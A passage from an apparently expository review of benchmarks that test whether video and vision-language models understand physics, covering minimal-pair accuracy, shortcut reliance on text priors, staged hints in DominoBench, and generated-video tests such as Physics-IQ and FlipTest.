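The newest comparison, from November 2026, is by Kim and colleagues, who tested open models with up to eight billion parameters.

| Model | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA-LM (4B and 8B versions) | 58.1 |
| PLM-8B | 49.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 45.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 with a language model | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.8 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 29.9 |
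| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 23.1 |

The figure for V-JEPA 2 comes from Meta's own paper, and Kim and colleagues measured the others. The best score has risen by 18 points since the benchmark came out, but is still 35 points below the human score. Part of the rise may come from training on material that resembles parts of the benchmark. V-JEPA-LM's training data included clips from Something-Something v2 and questions about whether simulated events were possible.

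This comparison excludes the much larger closed models that lead most other tests in late 2026. It shows that small open models often fail to base their answers on the difference between two clips, but the best current models may do much better.

A model may be able to pass a minimal-pair test without reasoning about physics. It fails if it gives both clips the same answer, but the clips must differ somewhere, and that difference may be easy to spot. For example, if a block ends up in the basket in one clip and on the floor in the other, the last frame is enough to tell whether it fell in. High pair accuracy would therefore show that a model uses the video, but not that it follows how one object moves another.

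### Naming an event without locating it

A model that uses the video to recognize a collision should be able to identify when and where it happens. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, April 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark of 1,560 clips of cooking, object handling and traffic. The clips cover gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction and changes of state. For each clip, the model must describe the event, give its start and end times, and draw a box around where it happens.

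The score for a time interval or box is the overlap between the model's answer and the stored answer, divided by the total that the two cover together. If an event lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the model answers 3 to 5, the two intervals share one second out of three, so the score is 0.33. If two equal squares are offset by half their width and half their height, the score is 0.14.

These are the results for three of the ten models, each of which led on at least one measure:

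| Model | Description correct | Overlap in time | Overlap in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.687 | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.378 | 0.560 | 0.073 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.319 | 0.547 | 0.042 |

VideoLLaMA3 led on a combined score. The model that was best at naming events was the second worst of the ten at timing them, and none averaged more than 0.073 on location. This could be because models often got the event from the question, but a model may also locate the right object and report its coordinates badly. The stored boxes may also be inaccurate, since software produced them and Osmanli and colleagues checked only about 120 of the records by hand. They found the boxes hardest to judge in first-person clips, where hands overlap objects, and in traffic scenes with several vehicles.

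The better timing scores are also ambiguous, because a model that always answered "the whole clip" would score 0.5 on any event that lasted half the clip.

Tests with damaged video give stronger evidence. Eight of the ten models got a higher combined score with the frames in random order than with the original clip, and eight did so with the frames grey and blurred. Osmanli and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from clips on which the model was already doing badly, and that shuffling tended to lower scores on clips where it had located the event well. So the models used the video for some clips, but for many others it made their answers worse or didn't help.

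The wording of the question also affected scores. For the same events, the average combined score fell from 1.78 with questions that emphasised the physics to 0.55 with neutral ones. Qwen3-VL's score fell from 2.55 to 0.11. Some of the fall may come from the marking, because the neutral questions had shorter stored descriptions, but such a large drop suggests that the physics wording helped the models answer.

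### Measured values and remembered ones

Numerical questions are another way to test whether a model answers from the video or from memory, because a remembered value stays the same when the evidence changes. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question gives one quantity, such as an object's size, and asks for another, such as its speed.

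In one example, the question gives the diameter of billiard balls as 57.4 millimetres and asks for the speed of the orange ball. If the ball is 20 pixels wide and moves 150 pixels in half a second, each pixel represents 2.87 millimetres and the ball travels about 430 millimetres, so its speed is about 86 centimetres per second. If the question gave the diameter as 574 millimetres, the answer should be ten times as large. A model that relied on how fast billiard balls usually roll would give much the same answer in both cases.

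The benchmark gives partial credit, so an answer that is 20% off earns 60% of the marks and one that is 50% off earns none. GPT-5.1 scored 53.1 on the whole benchmark, and people scored 55.6. For part of the benchmark, Li and colleagues also removed the video or changed the supplied quantity to an unrealistic value.

| Model | Video and true quantity | No video | Video and changed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
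| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Grok 4.1 kept 93% of its score without the video, and GPT-5 scored higher without it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models answer mainly from remembered knowledge. This conclusion is slightly too strong for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the video lowered their scores by 17 and 15 points, so they did use it, although they could get most of their score from typical values alone.

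The drops in the last column are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute them to models staying close to everyday values regardless of the values in the question. But in one of their case studies, GPT-5.1 was given a car length of 5,670 metres, used it in the calculation and reached an extreme answer. They count this as a failure to notice an absurd scale, although the task requires using the supplied length. A low score could therefore come from ignoring the new value or from using it and making some other mistake. Comparing the answers would show which happened, because making the supplied length ten times larger would make the answer ten times larger only if the model used that length.

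The clearest cases of models answering from prior knowledge involve falling objects. GPT-5.1 often gave a figure near 9.8 metres per second squared, the standard acceleration of gravity, even when the object in the video was accelerating at a different rate.

All these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. The comparison also doesn't include a score for people answering without the video. People know how fast cars and billiard balls move, so they too might keep much of their score without it.

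### Questions that language alone can answer

ChronoPhyBench, from June 2026, shows how much models can rely on text to answer questions that seem to test physics. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 10,000 videos of real events and had Gemini write questions about them, which experts then corrected or discarded. The team tested models on the questions with and without the video. In a third condition, models had the video but the text described it falsely, for example by saying that a train was moving right to left when it was moving left to right.

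| Model | Video and question | Question only | Video and misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.22 | 95.01 | 93.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.35 | 93.85 | 69.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.58 | 90.01 | 48.62 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.11 | 85.16 | 44.00 |

The video added only three to five points. Zhu and colleagues infer that leading closed models "frequently bypass visual reasoning entirely", but the figures for GPT-5.4 do not establish that. When a question can be answered from either the text or the video, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. A high score without the video does show a fault in the questions.

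Misleading text is a better test because the text and the video then disagree. The open models lost 28 to 46 points, so they must often have followed the text. GPT-5.4 lost fewer than five and may have checked the text against the clip. In the train example, only the clip could reveal the error, but some of the other false descriptions described physically wrong outcomes, which a model could reject from general knowledge. There is no score for the misleading questions without the video.

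In two other ChronoPhyBench tasks, the text gives almost no help in answering. In one, the model sees the start of an event and chooses the next frame from three or six pictures. In the other, it puts three or four later frames in order.

| Model | Next frame of 3 | Next frame of 6 | Order 3 frames | Order 4 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 40.5 |
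| GPT-5.4 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.0 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 23.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 29.5 | 17.0 | 28.0 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the written questions correctly but picked the right frame out of six only 37.5% of the time, a large weakness that the written questions did not reveal. GPT-5.5 scored more than four times the chance level on the frame task, so it was clearly using the pictures.

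These tasks also have visual shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues noticed that models often sorted frames by how much of the scene had changed, which gives the right order for many events but failed on a row of dominoes. Models also saw only eight frames of each video, so some may have missed the moment that mattered. The below-chance scores of some open models are weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that the frames actively misled them. On 400 questions with three options each, a guesser would usually score between about 29% and 38%, and InternVL3.5-38B's 29.5% is within that range.

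### When prior knowledge is an error

Defenders of the models can reply that knowing what usually happens is part of understanding physics. People rely on such knowledge too, and a viewer who assumes that a wooden block has the usual weight of wood is reasoning well. In the tower experiments by Battaglia and colleagues, the program that best matched human judgments combined uncertain information about the blocks with general rules of motion. Song and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say a benchmark that claims to test knowledge could be exempt from the requirement that its questions be unanswerable from text, although they applied that control to every benchmark.

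The clearer a clip is, the less weight a model should give to its prior expectation. Suppose dominoes fall in 95% of clips in which a ball rolls towards them, which is odds of 19 to 1. If a clip is dark and what is visible is only twice as likely when the dominoes stay up as when they fall, the odds become 19 to 2, and "they fell" is still the best answer, with a probability of about 90%. If the clip clearly shows them standing, what is visible might be 1,000 times as likely when they stay up as when they fall. The odds then become 19 to 1,000, and the probability that they fell is about 2%. A model that answers "they fell" for both clips is making a mistake on the clear one.

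Relying on prior knowledge is therefore an error when the clip or a quantity given in the question determines the answer and the model contradicts it, but not when the deciding fact can't be seen. Counterfactual questions require some prior knowledge because the video doesn't show the alternative, specifically knowledge of how objects move and push one another. Knowing how such scenes usually end is a poor substitute when details of the clip point to another outcome.

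*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of conflict with pairs of video clips. One clip shows an expected event, such as a ball knocking over dominoes. The other shows something impossible, such as a campfire burning underwater, or something possible but unexpected, such as a ball passing the dominoes without touching them. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both clips correctly, so guessing would score 25%. On the 168 test pairs, GPT-4o scored 31.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7%. Across models, accuracy was much higher on the expected events than on the impossible or unexpected ones.

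Poor perception does not fully explain these errors. Zhao and colleagues found that VideoLLaMA3 could identify the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. Extra training on physics knowledge, though, made it better at justifying the wrong answer, and it described in detail a collision that never took place. Training on matched pairs, with answers that began from what was visible, raised its score from 13.7% to 41.7%.

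The models in that study are old, but newer models still make the same error. One question in Song and colleagues' collection is about what happens in a cocoon, and the correct answer is that a butterfly turns back into an insect. Claude Opus 5, given a fixed set of frames, chose the usual order of events, as did all nine open models. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly when it could use tools to examine the video.

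### Which view the evidence favours

The results support the measurement view most directly. On about a third of the video benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, it was possible to score close to the best available result without any frames, so a high score on those benchmarks is not evidence of physical understanding, however understanding is defined. The shortcut view has good support for small open models, which often give the same answer when the decisive part of the clip changes, but it has less support as a claim about all models. GPT-5.5's results on choosing the next frame, and the gains from video on TOMATO and Vinoground, are hard to explain unless models get a good deal of information from the frames. The prediction view is compatible with these results, provided its supporters rely on tests that require the video.

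A decisive experiment would give the strongest current models new pairs of physical scenes that differ in only one relevant detail, such as whether the ball reaches the block. In half the pairs, the text and the clip would both point to the expected outcome, and in the other half they would conflict. The researchers would publish item accuracy, pair accuracy and the share of pairs with identical answers, along with scores for models and people given only the question. If a model scored near chance without the video and close to people's 92.9% pair accuracy with it, including on the surprising pairs, the text and typical outcomes could no longer explain its success. If its answers stayed the same when the clip changed, even a high score on an ordinary benchmark would not outweigh that failure.

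## Where wrong answers come from: seeing, finding the deciding quantity, or calculating

To predict whether a rolling ball will clear a pit, a model has to see the ball and the pit, work out that the ball's speed and the pit's width decide the outcome, and calculate how far the ball will fly. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and answers correctly only when all three are right. It will score about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A model that always gets the first two steps right but gets half its calculations wrong will score 50%. The scores are almost the same, although a calculator would fix most of the second model's errors.

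Staged tests separate the steps by completing one of them for the model. If the score rises sharply when the tester supplies exact positions, the model was probably misreading the picture. If it rises only when the tester also writes out the calculation, the error was in a later step. CRAFT's oracle baselines tested seeing this way by replacing the video clip with a written list of events. However, a step may be faulty even if help with it leaves the score unchanged, because a later mistake can still make the answer wrong.

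### Chain reactions in a single picture

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still pictures of chain reactions. Each picture is a side view, drawn on a grid, of person A about to push a ball. The ball sets off three to five mechanisms, such as pits, pendulums and seesaws, each of which can kill one person. The question is always "Who dies if A pushes the ball?" The prompt gives the densities of wood and stone, the strength of gravity and the ball's starting speed, and states that a person dies if any moving solid object touches them.

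Each item is paired with another that differs in one quantity, such as the width of a pit, by one to three grid steps. For lengths, a step is a quarter of a grid square. The change reverses the outcome for exactly one person, whom Ferrara calls the deciding person. The full benchmark has 427 of these minimal pairs, or 854 items, and random guessing would be right about the deciding person 50% of the time.

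A physics engine computes the outcomes. Near a tipping point, an outcome can depend on details of the software, so Ferrara reran each scene with finer time steps, with friction 10% lower and 10% higher, and with slightly bouncier objects. If anyone's fate changed, the scene failed this stability check. A scene passed the solvability check only if a short calculation with idealised physics gave the deciding person's correct fate in both twins. This check keeps quirks of the simulation out of the answer key, but also excludes scenes in which only a full simulation could settle the deciding step.

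Ferrara then removed 73 of the first 500 pairs because the simulator counted a figure as dead even though nothing touched it in the picture. Most of these deaths happened at ledges, so ledges now determine the outcome in only 27 pairs, compared with 62 to 70 for each of the other six mechanisms.

### Four hint levels and one seesaw

Models answer each item at four hint levels, each time in a new conversation that includes all the hints up to that level:

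- **No hint.** The model gets the picture, the rules and the question. The instructions already tell it to check any quantity that could change the outcome.
- **Nudge.** A general reminder to consider the quantitative details.
- **Pointer.** The deciding step, without what happens there.
- **Calculation.** The formula for that step and the numbers it needs, but not the answer.

In a separate text-only mode, a written description with exact coordinates replaces the picture.

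One scene shows what the last hint supplies. A stone ball sets off two rows of dominoes, and at the end of the chain a small wooden ball drops into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw. Person C lies under spikes on the same arm, and the right arm carries a stone counterweight. The pointer is to consider whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. The calculation compares two turning effects, each a mass multiplied by its distance from the pivot:

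1. The ball has a radius of 0.5 squares and wood has a density of 0.6, so its mass is 0.6 × π × 0.5², or about 0.47.
2. It comes to rest 4.35 squares from the pivot, so its turning effect is 0.47 × 4.35, or about 2.04.
3. The empty seesaw holds its left arm up with a turning effect of about 1.85.
4. Since 2.04 is more than 1.85, the left arm goes down and the spikes kill C.

In the twin, the counterweight is 1.50 squares wide instead of 1.25. The extra strip of stone has a mass of about 0.31 (0.25 × 0.50 × 2.5). At about 0.6 squares from the pivot, it would already cancel the ball's lead of 0.19, and the counterweight is at the end of a three-square arm, so the seesaw stays put and C survives. Claude Opus 5.5 swapped the two twins' answers without a hint but got both right when given the calculation.

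The hardest number to find is the 1.85, which Ferrara measured in the simulation. It is the turning effect of the right arm and counterweight minus that of the left arm, bucket and spikes. A model working from the picture has to estimate all of these, and an error of about 10% in the difference would change the answer.

### What each hint added

Three Claude models answered a subset of 124 items at every hint level, with pictures and with text. The table shows the percentage of items on which they were right about the deciding person.

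| Model | Input | No hint | Nudge | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Picture | 59 | 60 | 65 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Text | 64 | 60 | 68 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Picture | 58 | 60 | 73 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Text | 60 | 66 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picture | 57 | 59 | 59 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 60 | 53 | 61 | 79 |

Giving the models exact coordinates raised scores by at most 6 points when there was no hint. Even that gain may be noise, because Opus 5.5's score moved from 59% to 67% when Ferrara reran it with the same pictures and no hint. The pointer helped Sonnet 5.5 with pictures, but only the calculation produced a large gain for all three models. Ferrara concludes that misreading the picture explains few of the errors, and that the models lack the step from the scene to the number that determines the answer.

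The conclusion about seeing is reasonable for these three models, but coordinates are an imperfect substitute for accurate vision. A model has to assemble a long list of them into a scene, and mistakes in doing so could offset the benefit of exact positions.

Most models followed the same pattern on the full benchmark. In this table, "both twins" is the percentage of pairs in which the model correctly gave every person's fate in both items.

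| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, calculation | Both twins, no hint | Both twins, calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60 | 85 | 16 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59 | 82 | 16 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57 | 86 | 15 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
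| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 78 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 | 8 |

Without hints, the four Claude models were right about the deciding person in 57–61% of items, not much better than a coin flip. They were also overconfident. In 63–76% of items they put that person's chance of dying at either at least 80% or at most 20%, but these answers were right only 59–63% of the time.

The models did much better on everyone else, with 85–90% of answers correct. But most of those people survive, so answering "survives" every time would be correct for about 77% of them. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the models understand the rest of the chain.

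The calculation raised the Claude models to 82–86%, but it barely helped the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which apparently couldn't carry it out. It also corrects only one step. With the calculation, Opus 5.5 was right about the deciding person in 85% of items, but about everybody in only 62%.

### Why the GPT-6 models gained so little

GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest without hints, at 75%, but rose to only 80–81% with the calculation. Their averages combine large gains on some mechanisms with large losses on others. The table gives each model's percentage for the deciding person without a hint, then with the calculation.

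| Mechanism | What decides the outcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Where the ball flies after a drop | 82 → 98 | 85 → 98 |
| Pit | Whether the ball reaches the far rim | 70 → 93 | 78 → 93 |
| Jump | Whether the ball clears a wall, and where it lands | 70 → 72 | 93 → 72 |
| Pendulum | How far a hanging ball swings | 51 → 68 | 65 → 55 |
| Recess | Whether a notch in the ball faces down as it rolls over a person's head | 57 → 94 | 91 → 94 |
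| Seesaw | Which side has the larger turning effect | 61 → 99 | 66 → 98 |
| Dominoes | Whether a falling domino reaches the next one or a person | 49 → 78 | 49 → 62 |

On jumps, GPT-6-Astra fell from 93% to 72% when it received a calculation that always gives the right answer, and GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 91% to 74%. With the calculation, all seven leading closed models in the full test scored between 71% and 75% on jumps, including GPT-5.6-Sol, which had started at 59%. Something about this hint seems to cause errors in all of them. Ferrara observes that the calculations for jumps and pendulums have branches, since the ball may clear the wall or hit it, and that the Claude models often fail on them. The GPT-6 models may have been using a method that worked better for them and switched to the one in the hint.

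Their results also show that Ferrara's general conclusion, that the strongest models don't produce the deciding quantity on their own, is too broad. In the recess items, a model has to work out how far the ball has turned when it reaches the person. A ball with a radius of 0.6 squares turns by about 24 degrees for each quarter-square it rolls, and the person is unharmed only if the recess is within about 16 degrees of straight down. GPT-6-Astra was right in 91% of these items with no hint, which is hard to do without finding the relevant quantity and estimating it well.

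### Speeds that a still picture cannot show

For several mechanisms, the last hint includes the speed at which the ball arrives. A still picture doesn't show speed, so some of the gain could come from being told the speed rather than from better reasoning. A model can work out some speeds from the rules. In the seesaw scene, the first ball starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls down a slope 2.25 squares high, so it reaches about 5.6 squares per second if it rolls like a solid disc. Speeds later in the chain, after collisions and landings, are much harder to estimate. Ferrara did not measure how well the models estimate these speeds.

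The results by mechanism suggest that missing speeds are not the main problem. Without a hint, Opus 5.5 did best on ledges, pits and jumps, which all depend on speed. Dominoes depend only on heights and gaps, which can be read from the grid, yet both models in the table scored 49% on them. In one pair, widening a gap from 1.75 to 2.00 squares saves person D because the falling domino no longer reaches its neighbour. Wrong answers here might also come from physical assumptions that differ from the simulation's, such as that a domino struck near its foot by its neighbour will stay standing.

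A fairer test of the hint would give some models only the speeds and others only the formula. Human scores would also help, but DominoBench has none. Its pairs are close to tipping points, so people judging the seesaw by eye might also do little better than chance.

### Other staged tests and other weak steps

Models differ in which step they get wrong. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on physics problems with either the original diagram or an accurate description written by a person. With the description, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 44.0% to 62.1%, so many of its wrong answers came from misreading diagrams. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's score rose only from 26.2% to 28.7%, and LLaMA-4 Maverick's fell slightly. All of these models date from 2025, but the differences between them are a reason not to generalise from the three Claude models given DominoBench's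 text-only test.

In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with increasingly difficult questions about each computer-generated image. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 80.2% of questions about what was directly visible, 76.0% of those about relations, 60.9% of those requiring measurement and 47.3% of those combining several steps. Adding visual noise to the images lowered the scores of the ten models tested by at most 6.1 points, so Jawaid and colleagues infer that most failures don't come from illegible images. But a model can see a line clearly and still misjudge its length, and Opus 5's 15-point drop between relations and measurement suggests that this happens often.

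*New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the deciding quantity. In one task, a block has two possible masses and two possible levels of friction, and an image shows the result of one measurement. The model must either answer a question about a new push or choose the cheapest measurement that would settle it. For example, if the question is whether the block will pass a mark, and it would with either mass, measuring the mass wouldn't help. Each question comes with two images that call for different actions. The six open models, when answering directly, chose the same action for both images in at least 95% of pairs.

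However, this doesn't show that choosing was their main weakness. They also failed at the other steps, and a staged test can't be used to identify a single bottleneck when every step is weak. For example, Qwen2.5-VL 7B read the ruler correctly 83.7% of the time, but it answered only about half the questions correctly even when the prompt gave it both properties as numbers.

### Passing the parts and failing the whole

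Another approach is to ask about each step separately and check whether models that get the steps right also get the main answer right. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, did this with six models that are now old. They used 2,110 clips from Physion and Physion++, in which the main question is whether an object will reach a goal. Three perception subtests checked whether the model could identify the moving object, the goal, and anything that might block or hide the movement. Two physics subtests checked whether it could predict motion and judge spatial relations.

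Passing the perception subtests made almost no difference to accuracy on the main question. GPT-4o answered the main question correctly on 56.0% of the clips where it passed all three and on 54.4% of the others. For the physics subtests, the figures were 56.3% and 54.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on clips where it passed the physics subtests. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts, without understanding the scene well.

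A defender of the models can reply that unreliable subtests and near-chance scores would produce the same weak relationship even if every answer that wasn't a guess came from a proper understanding of the clip. Suppose a model works out 10% of the clips properly and guesses on the rest, which gives it 55% overall. If each perception subtest is only 85% reliable, the model passes all three on about 60% of the clips it has worked out. Suppose it also passes all three on 50% of the clips where it guesses. It would then be right on 55.9% of the clips where it passed and 54.1% of those where it failed, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result.

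The reply weakens the evidence for shortcuts, but it is a weak defense of the model, since it holds only if the model was guessing nine times out of ten. It also doesn't fit every model. OpenAI's o1 answered 60.1% of the main questions correctly when it passed both physics subtests and 48.6% when it didn't. One would expect such a gap if predicting motion helped o1 predict the outcome.

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet also report that GPT-4o had passed all five subtests on only 20.6% of the clips it got right. That figure means little without the same figure for the clips it got wrong. If it had passed all five on just 5% of those, the subtests would still be a good predictor of success.

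### Does supplying the causal structure help?

DominoBench's pointer tells a model where to look. A more detailed kind of help is a diagram of what affects what. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, drew such diagrams for CausalPhys, a benchmark of 3,062 questions about real images and videos. The questions cover four domains:

| Domain | Questions | Example |
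|---|---|---|
| Perception | 951 | Can these two vases nest inside each other? |
| Anticipation | 900 | Will the cars collide? |
| Intervention | 573 | Would the defender block the ball if he could jump a metre higher? |
| Goal orientation | 638 | Which tool would take this toy apart? |

Models had to explain their answers, and GPT-4o checked each explanation against the diagram. InternVL3-78B, the most accurate of the 11 models, answered 59% of the questions correctly. Its explanations included 70% of the relevant objects, properties and events, but only 31% of the causal links between them. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the models fail to combine what they recognise into a causal account.

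However, a missing causal link in a short explanation is weak evidence of missing knowledge, because the checker accepted a link only if the explanation stated it clearly, and people leave out obvious causes too. Explanations and answers can also be only loosely connected. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on correct answers alone, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 67.6%, while the share of causal links it mentioned fell from 21% to 9%.

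They then trained the same model on explanations based on the diagrams. Its accuracy reached 70.7%, and it mentioned 26% of the links. The diagrams improved the explanations, but most of the gain in accuracy would have come from training on the answers alone. The extra 3 points amount to nine questions in a test of 297, which could easily be chance. The model also improved by 4 points on PhysBench, a separate physics benchmark, but there is no score there for the version trained only on answers, so we can't attribute that gain to the diagrams.

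Tang and colleagues supplied the diagrams during training and did not test them as hints. DominoBench gives some idea of how such hints might work. Like the pointer, a diagram can show that the counterweight affects the seesaw, but the models needed to know by how much.

### When measuring is the hard part

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The model sees a picture of a scene close to a tipping point, such as a box near the edge of a table, and predicts what will happen. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 74.2% of a set of simulated scenes when it answered directly, but on more than 99% when it wrote code to measure the picture. Letting it run a physics engine as well changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the difficulty was mostly in measuring the picture.

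On DominoBench's 124-item test, the same model correctly identified the deciding person in 71% of items without a hint and 92% with the calculation. The two conclusions must therefore come from differences between the tests.

One difference is that each of these FlipTest scenes has a single threshold, whereas the deciding step in DominoBench is one of several in a chain and may require a formula with inputs that the picture doesn't show. In the FlipTest box task, the box falls if its centre of mass is beyond the edge, and the prompt mentions that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs. The model doesn't have to find the deciding quantity, and the calculation is a single comparison, so it mainly has to measure the overhang correctly.

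The tools also differed. In FlipTest, the measuring agent could run code and typically took about ten minutes per picture, whereas the direct model answered in one call with a one-sentence reason. Some of the agent's gain may therefore come from the extra time and exact arithmetic rather than better measurement. In DominoBench, the Claude models had no tools, while the GPT models ran in a restricted environment. If they could run code there, that might explain part of the GPT-6 models' lead, but not all of it, because GPT-5.6-Sol ran in the same environment and scored 59%.

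Researchers could find out by letting models measure DominoBench's pictures with code, without hints or a physics engine, and by giving FlipTest's direct model the measured distance. If code alone brought models close to 100% on DominoBench, then they can find the deciding quantity with enough time. If their scores stayed near 60 or 70%, Ferrara's diagnosis would be much stronger.

### Is finding the quantity part of the ability?

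Working out what matters in a scene is a large part of predicting what will happen in it, and a model that needs someone else to do this is closer to a student solving a textbook problem. This counts against calling the Claude models' unaided failures performance errors, as supporters of the prediction view might, even though most of the failures disappeared once the calculation was written out. The GPT-6 models support the prediction view better, because they answered more than 90% of the jump and recess items correctly with no help.

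The shortcut view can explain why the four Claude models gave the same answer to both twins in 50–69% of pairs. The models seem to describe a plausible chain reaction and miss the detail that changes its result. But answering that the chain kills everyone in its path is right for only 14% of items, and the models got 39–47% of items fully right, so they were not simply assuming that.

For the measurement view, the lesson is that a score should be reported with its test conditions, including the hints and tools the model had. Combining scores can hide what a staged test was designed to show. Ferrara also ranks models by a single number, DominoScore, which gives pendulums and jumps 55% of the weight because the Claude models did worst on them with the calculation. GPT-6.1-Sol has a DominoScore of 40 both with and without the calculation, although its accuracy rose from 67% to 98% on seesaws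 and fell from 91% to 74% on jumps.

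## Whether video models represent what decides an outcome

A video world model generates what happens next in a scene. When a box stands near the edge of a desk, how far it overhangs determines whether it falls. Researchers can vary the overhang and compare the videos the model generates to test whether it is sensitive to this quantity. They can also look for the quantity in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

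### Generated videos and real recordings

For Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 scenarios, including falling dominoes, a ball dropping into a crate and paint smearing across glass. Each recording lasts eight seconds. A model receives up to the first three seconds, or a single frame if it can't take more, and generates the other five.

Software then finds the pixels that change and measures how much the moving areas in the generated and real videos overlap. It measures this overlap by location alone, by location and time together, and by location weighted by the amount of movement. It also compares pixel values directly. No event repeats exactly, so the team filmed every scenario twice and scaled the results so that one real take scores 100% against the other.

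To measure realism, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip and asked it to pick out the generated one. Accuracy of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score (%) | Generated clip spotted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3 |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8 |
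| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 | 85.4 |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 | 79.8 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 | 81.3 |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 | 80.5 |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6 |

Sora's videos were by far the most convincing and had the lowest physics score. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism does not imply physical understanding, but the table supports this less strongly than it seems. Across the eight entries, more realistic models tended to score lower on physics (r = −0.46, not statistically significant). This negative correlation depends on Sora, which lost marks partly because it kept cutting to new shots. Without Sora, the correlation is about 0.2.

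Human judgments are better evidence that the two qualities differ. Participants compared pairs of slightly blurred videos and chose the more physically plausible one. They preferred VideoPoet to Sora in 19 of 25 comparisons, though the cuts may have influenced them too. When one video was real, they chose the generated one in 3 of 200 trials.

All of these models date from before 2025. Their scores also depend on how many frames they are given. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and VideoPoet and Lumiere both did better with several. Newer models could score well on this kind of test and still fail to represent what decides an outcome, because the test scores each scene separately. For example, a model that always makes dominoes fall gets full credit on every scene where they should fall.

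### FlipTest and the margin

FlipTest, from November 2026, compares a model's predictions for two nearly identical first frames that lead to opposite outcomes. Luo and colleagues define the difference with a single number, the margin *m*. The event happens if *m* is above zero and not if it is below. For a box on a desk, *m* is how far its centre of mass is past the edge. For a ball resting on the mouth of a pipe, *m* is the pipe's inner radius minus the ball's radius.

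The two frames of a simulated pair have margins of −δ and +δ, where δ is small. In one pair, the centre of mass of a 20-centimetre cube is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge of a desk in one frame and 2.9 centimetres beyond it in the other. Six of the 11 video models made the cube fall in both cases, and none of the 11 solved the pair.

The benchmark has 300 pairs, half of them simulated and half "real". Only 59 of the 300 real frames come from footage of actual events, and the others are edited photographs or synthetic stills. For each frame, each model received the frame and a prompt that named the possible outcomes, and generated one video. Two Gemini models judged what happened in the video. A pair counted as solved only if both judges found that both videos showed the correct outcome.

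Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, solving 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Random guessing would solve 25%. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and a version of Wan2.2 with extra training in reasoning averaged 14.0%, the same as the original.

Adding up the results of all 11 models shows how they failed:

| Result | Real pairs (%) | Simulated pairs (%) |
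|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 18.6 | 3.6 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Different outcomes, but wrong | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Unclear video, or judges disagree | 22.8 | 41.9 |

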